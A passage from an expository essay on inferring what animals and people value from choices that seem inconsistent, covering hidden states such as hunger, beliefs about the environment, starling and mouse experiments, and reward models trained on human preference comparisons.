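where m and n control the shape of the function. If m is 4, n is 2 and the animal isn't thirsty, drive is the square of the energy deficit. For an animal that is 20 units short, A reduces drive from 400 to 100, a reward of 300, while B reduces it to 196, a reward of 204. For an animal only 4 units short, A overshoots the set point by 6 and raises drive from 16 to 36, a reward of −20. B overshoots by 2, for a reward of 12. The preference reverses without any cost of time. Needs also compete. If the first animal is 20 units short of water as well, A's reward falls from 300 to about 153.

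This approach needs only a few fixed numbers to cover every state, including states that nobody has observed. But we have to measure the deficits or reconstruct them from what the animal has eaten and drunk. Also, the reward from a single meal may not explain the choice, because an animal that plans ahead may accept a larger deficit now to avoid a worse one later.

### The running example as a change of state

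We can easily fit the forager's choices by assuming that its state changed, but we could fit any other choices just as well. Suppose the forager was in one state when only A and B were available and in another when D was also available. In the first state, A and B are equally valuable. In the second, A is worth 0.69 more than B, and D is worth 1.10 less than B. These values reproduce every share in the data, but we chose the three values to match the only three independent shares, one from the small menu and two from the large one.

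To make the explanation credible, we need evidence that the forager was hungrier when D was available. Without D, it averaged 8 units of food and 7 seconds per item, or 1.14 units per second. With D, it averaged 8.62 units and 8.2 seconds per item, or 1.05 units per second. This 8% lower rate may have made it hungrier, which could explain why it took more of the large item. But the calculation assumes the next item was always available immediately. If the forager had to wait more than about 8.5 seconds between items, its intake rate was higher with D, and the same explanation would predict fewer choices of A. The data don't include the waiting time.

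A test modeled on the starling research would offer the forager only A and B right after it had been feeding with D available. If hunger caused the shift, the 2:1 ratio should persist for a while without D and disappear if extra food equalizes intake.

### Inferring a state that nobody measured

Researchers often have no record of the chooser's state. They can't infer it from the overall share of choices, since 65% for A could come from an animal that alternates between 90% and 40%, or between 100% and 30%, or that has a constant 65% chance of choosing A. The order of the choices helps, because hunger and thirst persist from one choice to the next. If our animal makes two choices in a row in the same state, both will be A in (0.81 + 0.16)/2 = 48.5% of pairs, compared with 42% if every choice were independent. A habit of repeating the last choice would produce a similar pattern, so the pattern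 suggests a hidden state but doesn't prove it.

Much of the recent work on changing rewards uses one set of recordings, in which ten water-restricted mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes for seven hours. One dead end had a water port that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modeled the reward at each location as a weighted sum of a few maps:

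reward at place x and time t = w₁(t)·m₁(x) + w₂(t)·m₂(x)

The maps stay fixed, while the weights change gradually. From 200 similar trips, the method recovered one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded the entrance, which the researchers called home. The water port was worth more at the start of a trip, and home was worth more after about six seconds. This model predicted new trips much better than methods with a fixed reward function. In a second group of mice, which had free access to water and no port in the maze, the method found a map that rewarded exploring.

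The method needs more than a hundred trips that follow a similar course. It also has no separate β, so if all the weights fell together, we couldn't tell whether the mouse cared less about its goals or was moving more erratically.

Ashwood and colleagues made the weights change gradually because thirst and fatigue do. Others think animals switch abruptly between goals, so *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) introduced a method with separate reward functions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), Ke, Wu and colleagues extended the idea by making the chance of switching goals depend on where the mouse is, and the reward for reaching a place depend on where it has just been. They divided the labyrinth recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps and found three modes, which they called water,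 home and explore. In the explore mode, the inferred reward for a mouse at the water port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying.

Ke and colleagues simulated 200 sequences from known rewards, including a water port that gave a reward only once per visit, and tried to recover those rewards with several versions of the model. All the versions with switching fitted better than a single reward function, but only the one that used both location and history recovered the rewards accurately, so a better fit does not guarantee correct rewards.

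The same method also gave plausible results for mice wandering in an empty arena. The best version had five modes, and the two that most strongly rewarded pausing became more common over time, as the mice slowed down. Including history in the rewards made predictions worse for these mice. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) again models change as gradual, using weights on shared components of movement that can overlap. Researchers can also compare inferred rewards with dopamine recordings, as *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

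### Hidden context in human feedback

The same problem arises when companies train chatbots on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The judgments depend on who the rater is and what the rater needs, but the reward model usually receives only the question and the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context. It includes a person's temporary states, differences between people, and differences in the criteria they use.

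They proved that fitting a softmax to such comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes that every pair comes up equally often. The result holds because each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number at the best fit. Under softmax, an answer with a higher value always has more predicted wins, so the order of the values matches the order of the wins.

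Borda count can rank a worse option first. Suppose 60% of raters are beginners and 40% are experts. Answer A is a step-by-step explanation, B is a brief summary, and C is a clumsy version of B.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to beginners (60%) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to experts (40%) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

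A has by far the highest average value, and most raters prefer it to each of the others. But B wins more comparisons overall, because everyone prefers it to C. B's value in the fitted softmax is about 0.3 higher than A's, so a chatbot trained on these values would give B, the brief summary.

Without C, the learned value of A would have been 0.41 higher than that of B. Adding C, which no rater likes best, reverses the order of A and B, so the learned values show a decoy effect even though every rater is perfectly consistent. The poor fit is a warning sign, since the fitted model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time when the true figure is 60%. With only two answers, there would be no such misfit.

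More comparisons wouldn't help, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. If beginners valued A at 1.1 instead of 10, they would make exactly the same choices, but B would then have the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone. The fitted order is normally correct, though, if hidden context acts like ordinary noise and adds an independent random amount to each answer's value, drawn from the same distribution for every answer.

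Their remedy is to estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. One version of the method attributed 47% of the variation in value to hidden context on the combined data, compared with 11% on the helpfulness data alone and 23% on the harmlessness data alone.

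They also measured how often reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A standard model did so for 25% of the prompts. A model that estimated a range for each answer's score, and used a value near the bottom of that range, did so for 13%, but was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness (66% instead of 68%). The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the same model did so for 32% of the prompts when it used the average instead.

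A range shows that raters disagree about an answer, but not which raters prefer which answer. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) lists later methods that fit several reward functions at once or try to infer each rater's context. Nowak's own model, for decisions about who should receive humanitarian aid first, combines eight sets of preferences according to what is known about the participant. It recovered hidden groups fairly well from a simulated population, but Nowak has not yet trained it on real choices.

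### With enough states, anything fits

If we allowed a new hidden state for every choice, we could say that whatever the animal chose was best in the state it was in, which would fit any data and predict nothing. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related point about rewards that change over time, which are harder to identify than fixed ones because many different rewards fit the behavior at every step. It proposes choosing the explanation with the fewest switches between rewards, or building all the rewards from a small set of shared features.

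The usual safeguard is to test the model on data not used for fitting, but this may not reveal how many states there are. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, used a small neural network to infer from a mouse's past which of several reward functions was active. With three reward functions, their model fitted the labyrinth mice better than Ke and colleagues' model, scoring −0.65 against −0.73 (closer to zero is better). Sheng and colleagues also varied the number of reward functions, for the mice and for recordings of people operating a robot arm.

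| Reward functions | Fit to new data, mice | Fit to new data, robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The fit improves with every reward function added. Sheng and colleagues settled on three for the mice, mainly because the maze had two obvious goals, water and home, which left exploration as the third. For the robot arm, they found that five or more produced fragments too short to interpret. Part of the improvement in fit may be an artifact. As they describe the method, the network's input at each step includes the move made at that step, so the network can pick whichever reward function best explains that move.

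Different methods also give different numbers of states for the same ten mice. The fit leveled off at two maps for Ashwood and colleagues, was best at three modes for Ke and colleagues, and was still improving at six reward functions for Sheng and colleagues. The three groups divided the recordings differently, which may explain some of the variation, but the number of states clearly depends on the method as well as on the mouse.

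Independent evidence about the state is a better safeguard. The starling experiment had such evidence because the experimenters controlled how much the birds ate. The safeguard is weaker when researchers identify the state from the same choices it is supposed to explain. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, two monkeys made 74,659 choices between combinations of drinks. The researchers treated the monkeys as sated once their choices moved outside the initial range of variation, so the choices alone can't show that satiety was the cause.

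Even a real, well-timed switch in behavior may not come from a change in the chooser. When a mouse in the labyrinth drinks and then heads home, it may be less thirsty. Or it may be as thirsty as before but have learned that the port stays empty for 90 seconds after a drink.

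## Modeling inconsistency as beliefs about the environment

If a mouse leaves the water port only because it expects no more water for a while, it still values water as much as before. To infer what the mouse values, an observer therefore needs to know what it expects. Less obviously, the menu of options can change what a chooser expects.

This happens because conditions in nature tend to persist. Fawcett and colleagues call this autocorrelation, meaning that what an animal finds resembles what it would find nearby or soon afterward. A bush that has berries now will probably have some in an hour, so each option on a menu is also evidence about future menus. If conditions changed completely at random from one moment to the next, the presence of one option could not affect the value of another.

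### An option as insurance

In 2007 Houston, McNamara and Steer published a model in which a well-adapted forager has intransitive preferences, and in 2013 Pete Trimmer published one in which such a forager violates regularity. Fawcett and colleagues explain the logic. The richest food is often in the most dangerous places. A well-fed animal should avoid the danger, and a starving one should accept it. For an animal in between, the best choice depends on whether it could recover from a run of bad luck.

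Suppose a bird in fair condition can feed in a safe patch or an exposed one. The safe patch has no predators, but one day in ten the bird finds no food there and becomes so weak that neither patch can save it. In the exposed patch the bird always finds food, but a hawk kills it 5% of the time. Now add a rich patch, where a hawk kills the bird 10% of the time but the food can save even a starving bird. Assume that any bird that feeds and escapes the hawk survives.

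| First choice | Survival without the rich patch | Survival with the rich patch |
|---|---|---|
| Safe patch | 90% | 99% |
| Exposed patch | 95% | 95% |
| Rich patch | not on the menu | 90% |

The bird should choose the exposed patch if the rich patch is unavailable, but the safe patch if it is available, because a bird that finds nothing in the safe patch can still go to the rich patch the next day and survive 90% of the time. Adding the rich patch raises the safe patch's share of first choices from zero to 100%, even though the bird goes on to visit the rich patch only one time in ten. This violates regularity, yet the bird makes no mistakes and cares only about survival. Hunger can't explain the change either, because the bird is in the same condition on both menus.

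The insurance is worthless if the rich patch may be gone tomorrow. The bird should return to the exposed patch if the chance that the rich one persists is below about 56%. Waksberg and colleagues argued that irregular choice could outcompete consistent choice even without autocorrelation. Fawcett and colleagues object that this comparison excluded every rule that depends on the animal's energy reserves, including the best one.

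### Options that vanish or return

In the 2014 model by McNamara and colleagues, the forager maximizes its long-term rate of energy gain. The model does not require danger or changing reserves. According to the University of Bristol, where the researchers worked, the result depends on two premises: current options indicate what will be available soon, and the options do not all take the same amount of time to handle.

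*The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens, 2017) works through a simple case with three food items. The large item gives 20 units of energy and takes 20 units of time, the medium item gives 18 and takes 10, and the small item gives 8 and takes 5. The large and medium items always vanish after one unit of time, whether or not the forager takes them. The small item stays, so the forager can take it repeatedly. An item that is missing at the start never appears. We can compare what the forager could gain in 20 units of time.

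| Menu | Best plan | Energy | Next best plan | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, small | Small four times | 32 | Large | 20 |
| Medium, small | Medium, then small twice | 34 | Small four times | 32 |
| Large, medium | Large | 20 | Medium, then nothing | 18 |
| All three | Medium, then small twice | 34 | Small four times | 32 |

The forager should prefer small to large, medium to small, and large to medium, so its preferences form a cycle. Adding the small item to a menu of large and medium also changes the best first choice from large to medium, even though the forager doesn't take the small item first.

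The cycle exists only because the forager can gain almost nothing in the time left after finishing the medium item. If it could earn more than 0.2 units of energy per unit of time elsewhere, the 10 units of time left over would be worth more than 2 units of energy. The forager would then prefer the medium item to the large one, and its preferences would be transitive. Huneman and Martens chose extreme probabilities to keep the example simple. In the original model, items can also return, and violations appear only for some combinations of food values and probabilities.

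The same reasoning applies to people who can do only one thing at a time. The University of Bristol gives the example of a developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. Even if house B is better than house A when only those two are for sale, a third house can make A the best one to buy now, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

### Whether any rule has been broken

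The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that he saw "nothing anomalous or even surprising" in the 2014 result (*Why 'irrational' choices can be rational*, 2014). He thought the choices only seem to break the rules because there are really more than three options, and the modeler's descriptions of the options omit their chances of appearing and disappearing. Huneman and Martens likewise argue that many such cases can be redescribed so that no axiom fails.

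Redescribing the options removes the cycle among the three food items. "Medium, then small twice" and "medium, then nothing" are different options, worth 34 and 18. If we rank whole plans instead of items, their values are 34, 32, 20 and 18, and the forager picks the highest-ranked plan available on every menu.

But this reply means giving up the assumption that made reward inference simple, that an observer can identify an option by looking at it. Someone who records only that the forager took the medium item can't tell which of two options it chose without knowing what it expected to happen next. And an observer who can redefine the options after seeing the choices can make any behavior consistent, just as one who can add hidden states can explain any behavior. Redefining the options is informative only if there is evidence of the forager's expectations besides its choices, such as a record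 of how often each item vanished.

### The running example as a change in the background rate

Our forager's choices among A, B and D fit a simpler version of this idea. While it handles one item, it can't look for others, so a forager that maximizes its rate of gain should charge each item for the time it takes. The charge per second is the background rate, the gain per second that it expects from the rest of its environment. Writing ρ for this rate, an item's value is

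v = food − ρ × time

Suppose that without D, a forager expects 0.667 units of food per second. A is then worth 10 − 6.67 = 3.33 and B is worth 6 − 2.67 = 3.33, so the forager chooses them equally often. Now suppose that adding D, a poor decoy, makes the forager expect only 0.551 units per second.

| Option | Food | Time (seconds) | Value at 0.667 | Value at 0.551 | Predicted share with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
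| A | 10 | 10 | 3.33 | 4.49 | 60% |
| B | 6 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.80 | 30% |
| D | 8.2 | 10 | 1.53 | 2.69 | 10% |

Time spent on an item now lowers its value less. This raises the value of every item, but it raises A's more than B's because A takes longer. A's advantage over B is 0.69, and softmax choice with β = 1 gives the observed shares. A unit of food is worth the same on both menus.

The forager's intake alone probably could not have lowered the rate this much. If the forager waits 5 seconds between items, it gets 8 units every 12 seconds from choices without D, which is the assumed rate of 0.667. With D and the same wait, the rate would be 0.653, and the ratio of A to B would rise only from 1:1 to about 1.09:1. For the rate to fall to 0.551, the wait would have to grow to about 7.4 seconds. So the explanation requires the forager to treat D as a sign that food will be harder to find, not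 just as slightly worse food.

An observer who ignored the value of the forager's time would badly misjudge how much it values each food. Because the forager chose A and B equally often, the observer would conclude that 6 units of food from B are worth as much as 10 from A, and might look for a nutrient that makes B's food more valuable. When D was available, the forager chose B three times as often as D, so the observer would also conclude that 6 units from B are worth more than 8.2 from D.

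The good fit is again weak evidence, because we chose β and the two rates to produce it. But the model makes a testable prediction. A and D take the same time, so the background rate can't affect the choice between them. The forager should choose A about six times as often as D in both rich and poor environments, and should choose B more often relative to A and D as the environment improves.

### Assumptions built in by past environments

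The forager in this example learns something from the menu that may be true. In most laboratory tests, though, the current options don't predict future ones. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that animals may still respond as if they did, because the rules they follow evolved in environments where current options were informative about future ones. An expectation an animal forms from its own experience should change when that experience changes, but an assumption built into its way of choosing may not.

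The clearest example is an experiment with starlings in *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015). The birds chose between two keys. One, called Info, led to food 20% of the time, and its color changed right after the choice to show whether food was coming. The other, Noninfo, led to food 50% of the time, but its color didn't indicate whether food was coming. Either way, the outcome came 10 seconds after the choice, and the next trial began 25 seconds later. The birds could do nothing with the information, so choosing Info just gave them 60% less food than choosing Noninfo.

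The six birds in the first experiment chose Info 99.9% of the time in the last three sessions. The researchers then made Info even worse.

| Chance of food from Info | Choices of Info | Food lost, compared with always choosing Noninfo |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 15% | almost all | about 70% |
| 10% | almost all | about 80% |
| 5% | about 75% | 67.5% |
| 0% | very few | very little |

At 5% the birds varied a lot, and their average was not significantly different from an even split. They did understand the colors. When the researchers let them choose directly between colors, they preferred the one that guaranteed food to the uncertain ones in 83% to 89% of choices, and chose the one that guaranteed no food in only 4% to 6%.

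Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by comparing the keys to prey. A predator that sees its prey is certain to escape looks for something else, so it rarely spends time on a chase it knows is hopeless. Starlings may therefore never have evolved to count such time against an option. If the bird counts only the seconds it waits with some hope of food, Info takes 10 seconds per meal and Noninfo takes 20, because half of the uncertain waits end without food. Info then looks twice as good, whatever its chance of food.

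A second experiment, with 17 birds in three groups, tested this account. In one group, the informative color appeared only after the 10-second wait. These birds almost never chose Info, as expected if the wait counts against an option when its outcome is still uncertain. In another group, the researchers removed the color that promised food but kept the one that ruled it out. If birds chose Info for the thrill of an unexpected good sign, they should now have preferred Noninfo. They did at first, but they switched after a few sessions and ended up choosing Info 97.7% of the time. A control group that repeated the original procedure chose it 97.9% of the time.

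The explanation also assumes that the birds ignore the 25 seconds between trials. Suppose they could abandon every hopeless wait and go straight to the next 25-second gap. Info would then yield 0.2 meals every 27 seconds, or 0.44 a minute, while Noninfo would yield 0.5 meals every 35 seconds, or 0.86 a minute. Even then, Info would be better only if the gap were shorter than about 3.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that the birds must neglect both the hopeless waits and the gaps. They argue that the gap doesn't count because it is common to both keys, and that wild starlings usually meet one food item at a time and decide whether to pursue it or keep searching. In line with this, the birds' delay in pecking each key when it appeared alone predicted which one they would choose when both appeared.

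A simpler possibility is that starlings like to know early whether food is coming. That would explain why they preferred Info, why the preference disappeared when the information came late, and why it reversed when Info never led to food and so had nothing to reveal. The experiment shows that the timing of information matters, but it doesn't show whether the birds value information itself or choose as if they could use it.

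### What a naive learner would make of the starlings

Suppose we fit a softmax to the starlings' choices between the two keys, with β at 1 and the chance of food as the only thing they might care about. A 99.9% preference for the key that gives 0.3 fewer meals per choice corresponds to log odds of 6.9. The fit would therefore give a meal a value of about −23, implying that starlings are averse to food.

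The birds' choices between colors would correct this mistake. They imply that a meal is worth between 3.6 and 6.0, depending on which colors we compare. To reconcile these figures with the preference for Info, the learner would have to add a reward for information worth between 1.5 and 2.2 meals. A feeder designed to maximize this reward function would give the birds a lot of information but 60% less food than it could.

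If the abandoned-chase explanation is right, the reward function needs to include only food. The birds' error is in how they count time, and the learner would have to include that error in the behavioral model to recover the value of food.

Waiting until the birds had more experience would not help. In the group without the color that promised food, the birds at first chose the key that gave more food, then moved away from it as they learned how the keys worked. An observer who dismissed the early choices as beginners' mistakes would have excluded the ones that brought the most food.

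This also makes it doubtful that "belief" is the right word. In prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between gambles, people act as if they had altered the true probabilities. *Debiasing or regularisation* discusses whether a good fit to this theory would justify saying that a person holds false beliefs. To call a choice mistaken on those grounds, we would need to know how the chooser described the options to herself, and there may be no answer if her thinking works quite differently from the model. The starlings chose as if hopeless waits didn't matter, but this doesn't show that they had any belief about those waits.

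### Inference in human choices

People also bring expectations to experiments where those expectations don't help them. Many gamblers and sports fans believe in a "hot hand", the idea that success makes further success more likely, even when each result is independent of the last. Fawcett and colleagues cite experiments with computer-based foraging and gambling tasks, which largely support the view that people expect good and bad outcomes to come in clusters. Someone with this expectation will tend to return to an option that has just produced a good outcome. A model that assumes she knows the outcomes are independent would treat these returns as random errors or as a liking for repetition.

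Decoy effects in shopping may have a similar explanation. Huneman and Martens describe buyers who prefer a $150 television to a $200 one, but choose the $200 one when the shop also offers one for $500. A shopper who knows little about televisions could reasonably take the $500 model as evidence that cheap ones lack something worth paying for. If so, the effect should be weaker among people who know all three models well. We can't tell from the shift in choices alone whether the buyers learned something or compared the prices differently.

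Impatience may also reflect beliefs about the environment rather than preferences. In a general framework for evaluating delayed rewards, Fawcett, McNamara and Houston argue that an animal's willingness to wait should depend on whether the reward will still be available and what it could gain in the meantime. Suppose a woman takes $60 today rather than $100 in a month. She may care much less about next month than about today, or she may care about both equally but think there is more than a 40% chance that the later payment will never arrive. In the first case, impatience is part of her reward function. In the second, she should be willing to wait if the payment is guaranteed. Trimmer suggested to Nature News that the 2014 model might apply to people choosing among savings schemes that could later be withdrawn, though he added that error is often the simplest explanation for odd choices.

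### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

If choices depend on both beliefs and rewards, we can try to estimate both at once. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman published an early Bayesian method for doing this when choosers may hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. The researcher lists possible combinations of beliefs and rewards, calculates how likely the observed behavior would be under each, and weights each combination by that likelihood and by how plausible it was beforehand.

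Suppose a woman walks past an open café to a noodle shop, finds it closed, and goes back to eat at the café. A learner that looked only at where she ate would conclude that she prefers the café. Suppose a second learner also considers her beliefs, and starts with even odds on which place she prefers and on whether she thought the noodle shop was open. It assumes that she would walk to the noodle shop 90% of the time if she prefers noodles and thought the shop was open, and 10% of the time otherwise. Seeing her walk there raises its probability that she prefers noodles from 50% to 83%.

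The answer depends heavily on what we assume about her beliefs. If we had thought there was only a 10% chance that she believed the shop was open, the probability would have been 64%. If we had been sure she knew it was closed, the probability would have stayed at 50%, because the walk would be an equally strange mistake whichever preference she had.

A person's beliefs can also change while we observe her choices. A viewer of a film service may sample several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are weak evidence of what she enjoys. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning in this way. The observer sees the person's choices but not the rewards she learns from. The paper points out that earlier methods for learning a person's errors,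 including the one by Evans and colleagues, assume that the person's way of choosing stays fixed.

They consider two kinds of learner. One is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks toward zero. An observer can identify the best option by watching such a learner and guessing whatever it chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that option is. If a bird always visits patch A, for example, its choices don't show whether patch B is worth almost as much or hardly anything.

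The other kind of learner chooses by softmax, using reward estimates that become more accurate over time. Because its choices remain partly random, they continue to show how the options compare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards can estimate each reward with increasing accuracy by treating the learner's overall choice shares as if they came from a single softmax. They proved similar results for choices that form sequences.

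Our bird with two patches shows why this works. Suppose it doesn't know at first that patch A is better and splits its first 20 visits evenly, then goes to A 80% of the time. After 100 visits, A's share is 74%, and the estimated difference in value is 1.05 instead of the correct 1.39. After 1,000 visits, A's share is 79.4% and the estimate is 1.35, because the early visits are a smaller fraction of the data and bias the estimate less.

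This guarantee holds only if the chooser's estimates approach the truth. A starling that never learns to count the time it spends waiting with no hope of food fails this condition, however long we watch it. The method would converge on the value the bird acts on, including its preference for Info.

### Why beliefs and rewards trade off

More choices of the same kind can't separate beliefs from rewards. To see why, write the total value of taking option x as its immediate reward plus what the chooser expects to gain afterward:

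total value of x = r(x) + Σ p(next | x) · V(next)

Here p(next | x) is the probability the chooser gives to each situation that might follow, V(next) is the value of being in that situation, and Σ means that we add up over all of them. Rawat and Rust use an equation of this form, with future gains discounted, as the common starting point for methods in economics and computer science. Choices depend only on the total. If we replace the chooser's beliefs with any others, we can adjust r(x) to make up the difference and leave every total unchanged. The two explanations then predict exactly the same choices in the situations we have observed. (Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem extends the problem to other features of the chooser.)

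In the running example, we can infer from the even split between A and B only that A's extra reward equals the reward forgone during its six extra seconds. Our estimate of A's extra reward therefore depends on the background rate we assume.

| Assumed background rate (units per second) | Inferred extra reward from A's food |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.333 | 2 |
| 0.667 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 |

Every row fits the choices equally well, so the choices alone can't show whether D changed the rewards. If we assume the rate was the same on both menus, D must have changed the reward from A or B by 0.69, but if we let the rate vary, the rewards can stay the same.

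When two explanations fit the choices equally well, we can decide between them by measuring what the chooser expects. People can tell us how likely they think a payment is to arrive, although they may not choose according to what they say. For an animal, we can record how much reward it has been getting per second and use that to estimate the background rate it expects, as long as it has had time to learn that rate.

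We can also change animals' expectations directly. Fawcett and colleagues suggest exposing groups of animals to environments that switch between rich and poor at different speeds. The behavioral ecologist Tanya Latty told Nature News that researchers could train animals on food items with different chances of vanishing and returning. If the animals learn these chances, their preferences should shift in the direction the models predict, even though the food stays the same. To change assumptions that individuals can't unlearn, Fawcett and colleagues propose letting fruit flies or roundworms evolve for many generations under different patterns of change.

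Sometimes an experimenter can arrange the options so that the unknown belief no longer matters. If A took 4 seconds, like B, both would take the same time away from other foraging, so the background rate wouldn't affect the choice between them. Our forager should then choose A about 98% of the time, with or without D, because 10 units of food are worth 4 more than 6. Vasconcelos and colleagues did something similar when they delayed the information until the wait was over. When neither key gave early information, the starlings chose the one that gave more food, and even a naive learner would have inferred that they value food.

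## Modeling inconsistency as a rule for valuing and choosing

The starlings that gave up food for early information may have counted time in a way that works only when a predator can abandon a chase. Other inconsistencies may also come from rules that serve an animal well on average but fail in particular cases. Some of these rules govern how an animal stores the value of an option, and others govern how it chooses among options.

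### Value stored while hungry

An animal has to learn what an option is worth before it can choose well, and it may store how much a food benefited it when it ate it. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) call this state-dependent valuation learning in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*. Most models of hunger instead assume that an animal values food according to how hungry it is when it chooses.

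In one experiment, starlings learned to peck one key when they were hungry and another when they had just eaten. The key they learned after eating always delivered food in 10 seconds. The key they learned while hungry took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. When the birds later chose between the two, they preferred the key they had learned while hungry, though the strength of the preference depended on the extra delay. How hungry they were during the test made no difference. Experiments with pigeons, fish and grasshoppers gave results consistent with these.

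Effort can have the same effect as hunger. Starlings that had to make more flights to use one key than another later preferred the first key, even though the test required no flying. This resembles the sunk-cost fallacy in people, who value something more because they have already put money or effort into it. Kacelnik and colleagues point out that the birds were choosing to get without effort what they used to work for, rather than choosing to work harder.

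The earlier assumption that an animal's benefit is the square root of its reserves shows how this misleads an observer. A bird with 10 units in reserve that eats 6 more gains √16 − √10 = 0.84. With 100 units in reserve, it gains only √106 − √100 = 0.30. If the bird stores these gains as the values of two keys and chooses by softmax with β = 1, it will pick the key it learned about when hungrier 63% of the time, although both give the same food. Adjusting for the bird's current hunger won't remove this difference, so the observer needs a record of how hungry the bird was when it learned about each key.

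### The same delay in different company

An option's stored value can also depend on what else was available during learning. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) repeated an earlier experiment with four keys, here called P, Q, R and S. Each key gave two food pellets after a fixed delay.

| Key | Delay (seconds) | Learned beside | Rank in its setting |
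|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | Q | better |
| Q | 10 | P | worse |
| R | 10 | S | better |
| S | 20 | R | worse |

During training, the birds saw only one key at a time. The experimenters adjusted the gaps between trials so that both settings provided food at the same rate, which makes hunger an unlikely explanation for any difference. They then added occasional choices between keys from different settings. Q and R offered the same food after the same delay, but the seven birds chose R 69.7% of the time, and every bird chose it more than half the time. The birds also chose P over R 80.2% of the time.

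The birds seemed to remember the delays correctly. In some trials the key stayed lit for a minute without giving food, and the birds pecked fastest around the time food normally came. Their pecking patterns for Q and R did not differ detectably. Houston and Wiesner (2020), in *Gains v. losses, or context dependence generated by confusion?*, found that memory errors could account for a context effect in a different starling experiment. Here, though, mixing up the two keys in a setting would have made Q seem quicker and R slower, so the birds should have preferred Q.

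A learner that read these choices as values, with β set to 1, would infer that R is worth 0.83 more than Q and P is worth 1.40 more than R, even though the food is identical. P and R were each the better key in their setting, and their delays differ by 5 seconds, so each second of waiting lowers the inferred value by about 0.28. R's advantage over Q is therefore equivalent to getting the food about 3 seconds sooner.

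A test in the original experiment gives a rough check on this figure. Starlings showed no preference between Q and a 14-second key that they had learned alongside a 28-second one. By that measure, being the better key in its setting was worth about 4 seconds. When the 10-second and 14-second keys appeared in the same setting, before and after this test, the birds preferred the shorter delay.

Starlings evidently remember something about both the delay and the rank, but other species may remember less. *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options* (2022) reports that when bees compare options from different settings, they remember only how each option ranked. An observer could learn from such choices which option had been better in its own setting, but not how much better.

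### Relative value in people and rats

People and rats make a similar mistake, according to *Humans and Rats*, a 2026 summary by INCIA, a neuroscience institute in Bordeaux. It describes a study by Lachlan Ferguson, Magdalena Soukupova and colleagues in which people played for money and rats for food. Both learned by trial and error to choose within two fixed pairs of images, one richer than the other. When the researchers then offered the worse option from the rich pair against the better option from the poor pair, both species preferred the option from the poor pair, even though it paid off less often. The model that best explained the choices compares each outcome with the average reward in its setting.

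Suppose the options in the rich pair pay off 90% and 60% of the time, and those in the poor pair 40% and 10%. The averages are 75% and 25%. If the chooser subtracts a fraction w of the average when it stores a value, the two options in the final test have stored values of

60 − 75w and 40 − 25w

The chooser prefers the worse option whenever w is above 0.4. If we know w and which options the chooser learned together, we can add back what it subtracted and recover the true order. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026) includes a weight of this kind. In its equations, an outcome's value depends partly on its position in the range of all outcomes and partly on its position in the range available on that trial.

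Estimating w is harder than using it. We can't estimate w from choices within a pair, because the chooser subtracts the same amount from both options. Choices between pairs depend on w, but also on how much the chooser values each option, which is what we want to find out. The starling experiment avoids this problem because Q and R gave the same food after the same delay, so any preference between them had to come from something other than the food.

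Habit could also explain the human and rat results. During training, a good learner chooses the better option in each pair more often, and it may later repeat that choice without valuing the option more. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) reanalyzes six human datasets with this possibility in mind. Habit is less likely to explain the starling results, because the birds encountered each key equally often and with no alternative available.

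Storing relative values may have benefits that outweigh these mistakes. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) conclude that storing values this way helps people learn but later leads to irrational preferences.

### Would the hunger rule help an animal survive?

Kacelnik and colleagues think state-dependent valuation is probably adaptive in the wild, where food tends to be most beneficial when it is scarce and animals are hungry. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2012) built a model in which natural selection could favor this rule. In *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, Halpern and Seeman (2016) tested simpler rules in the same model and found that the simpler rules did better.

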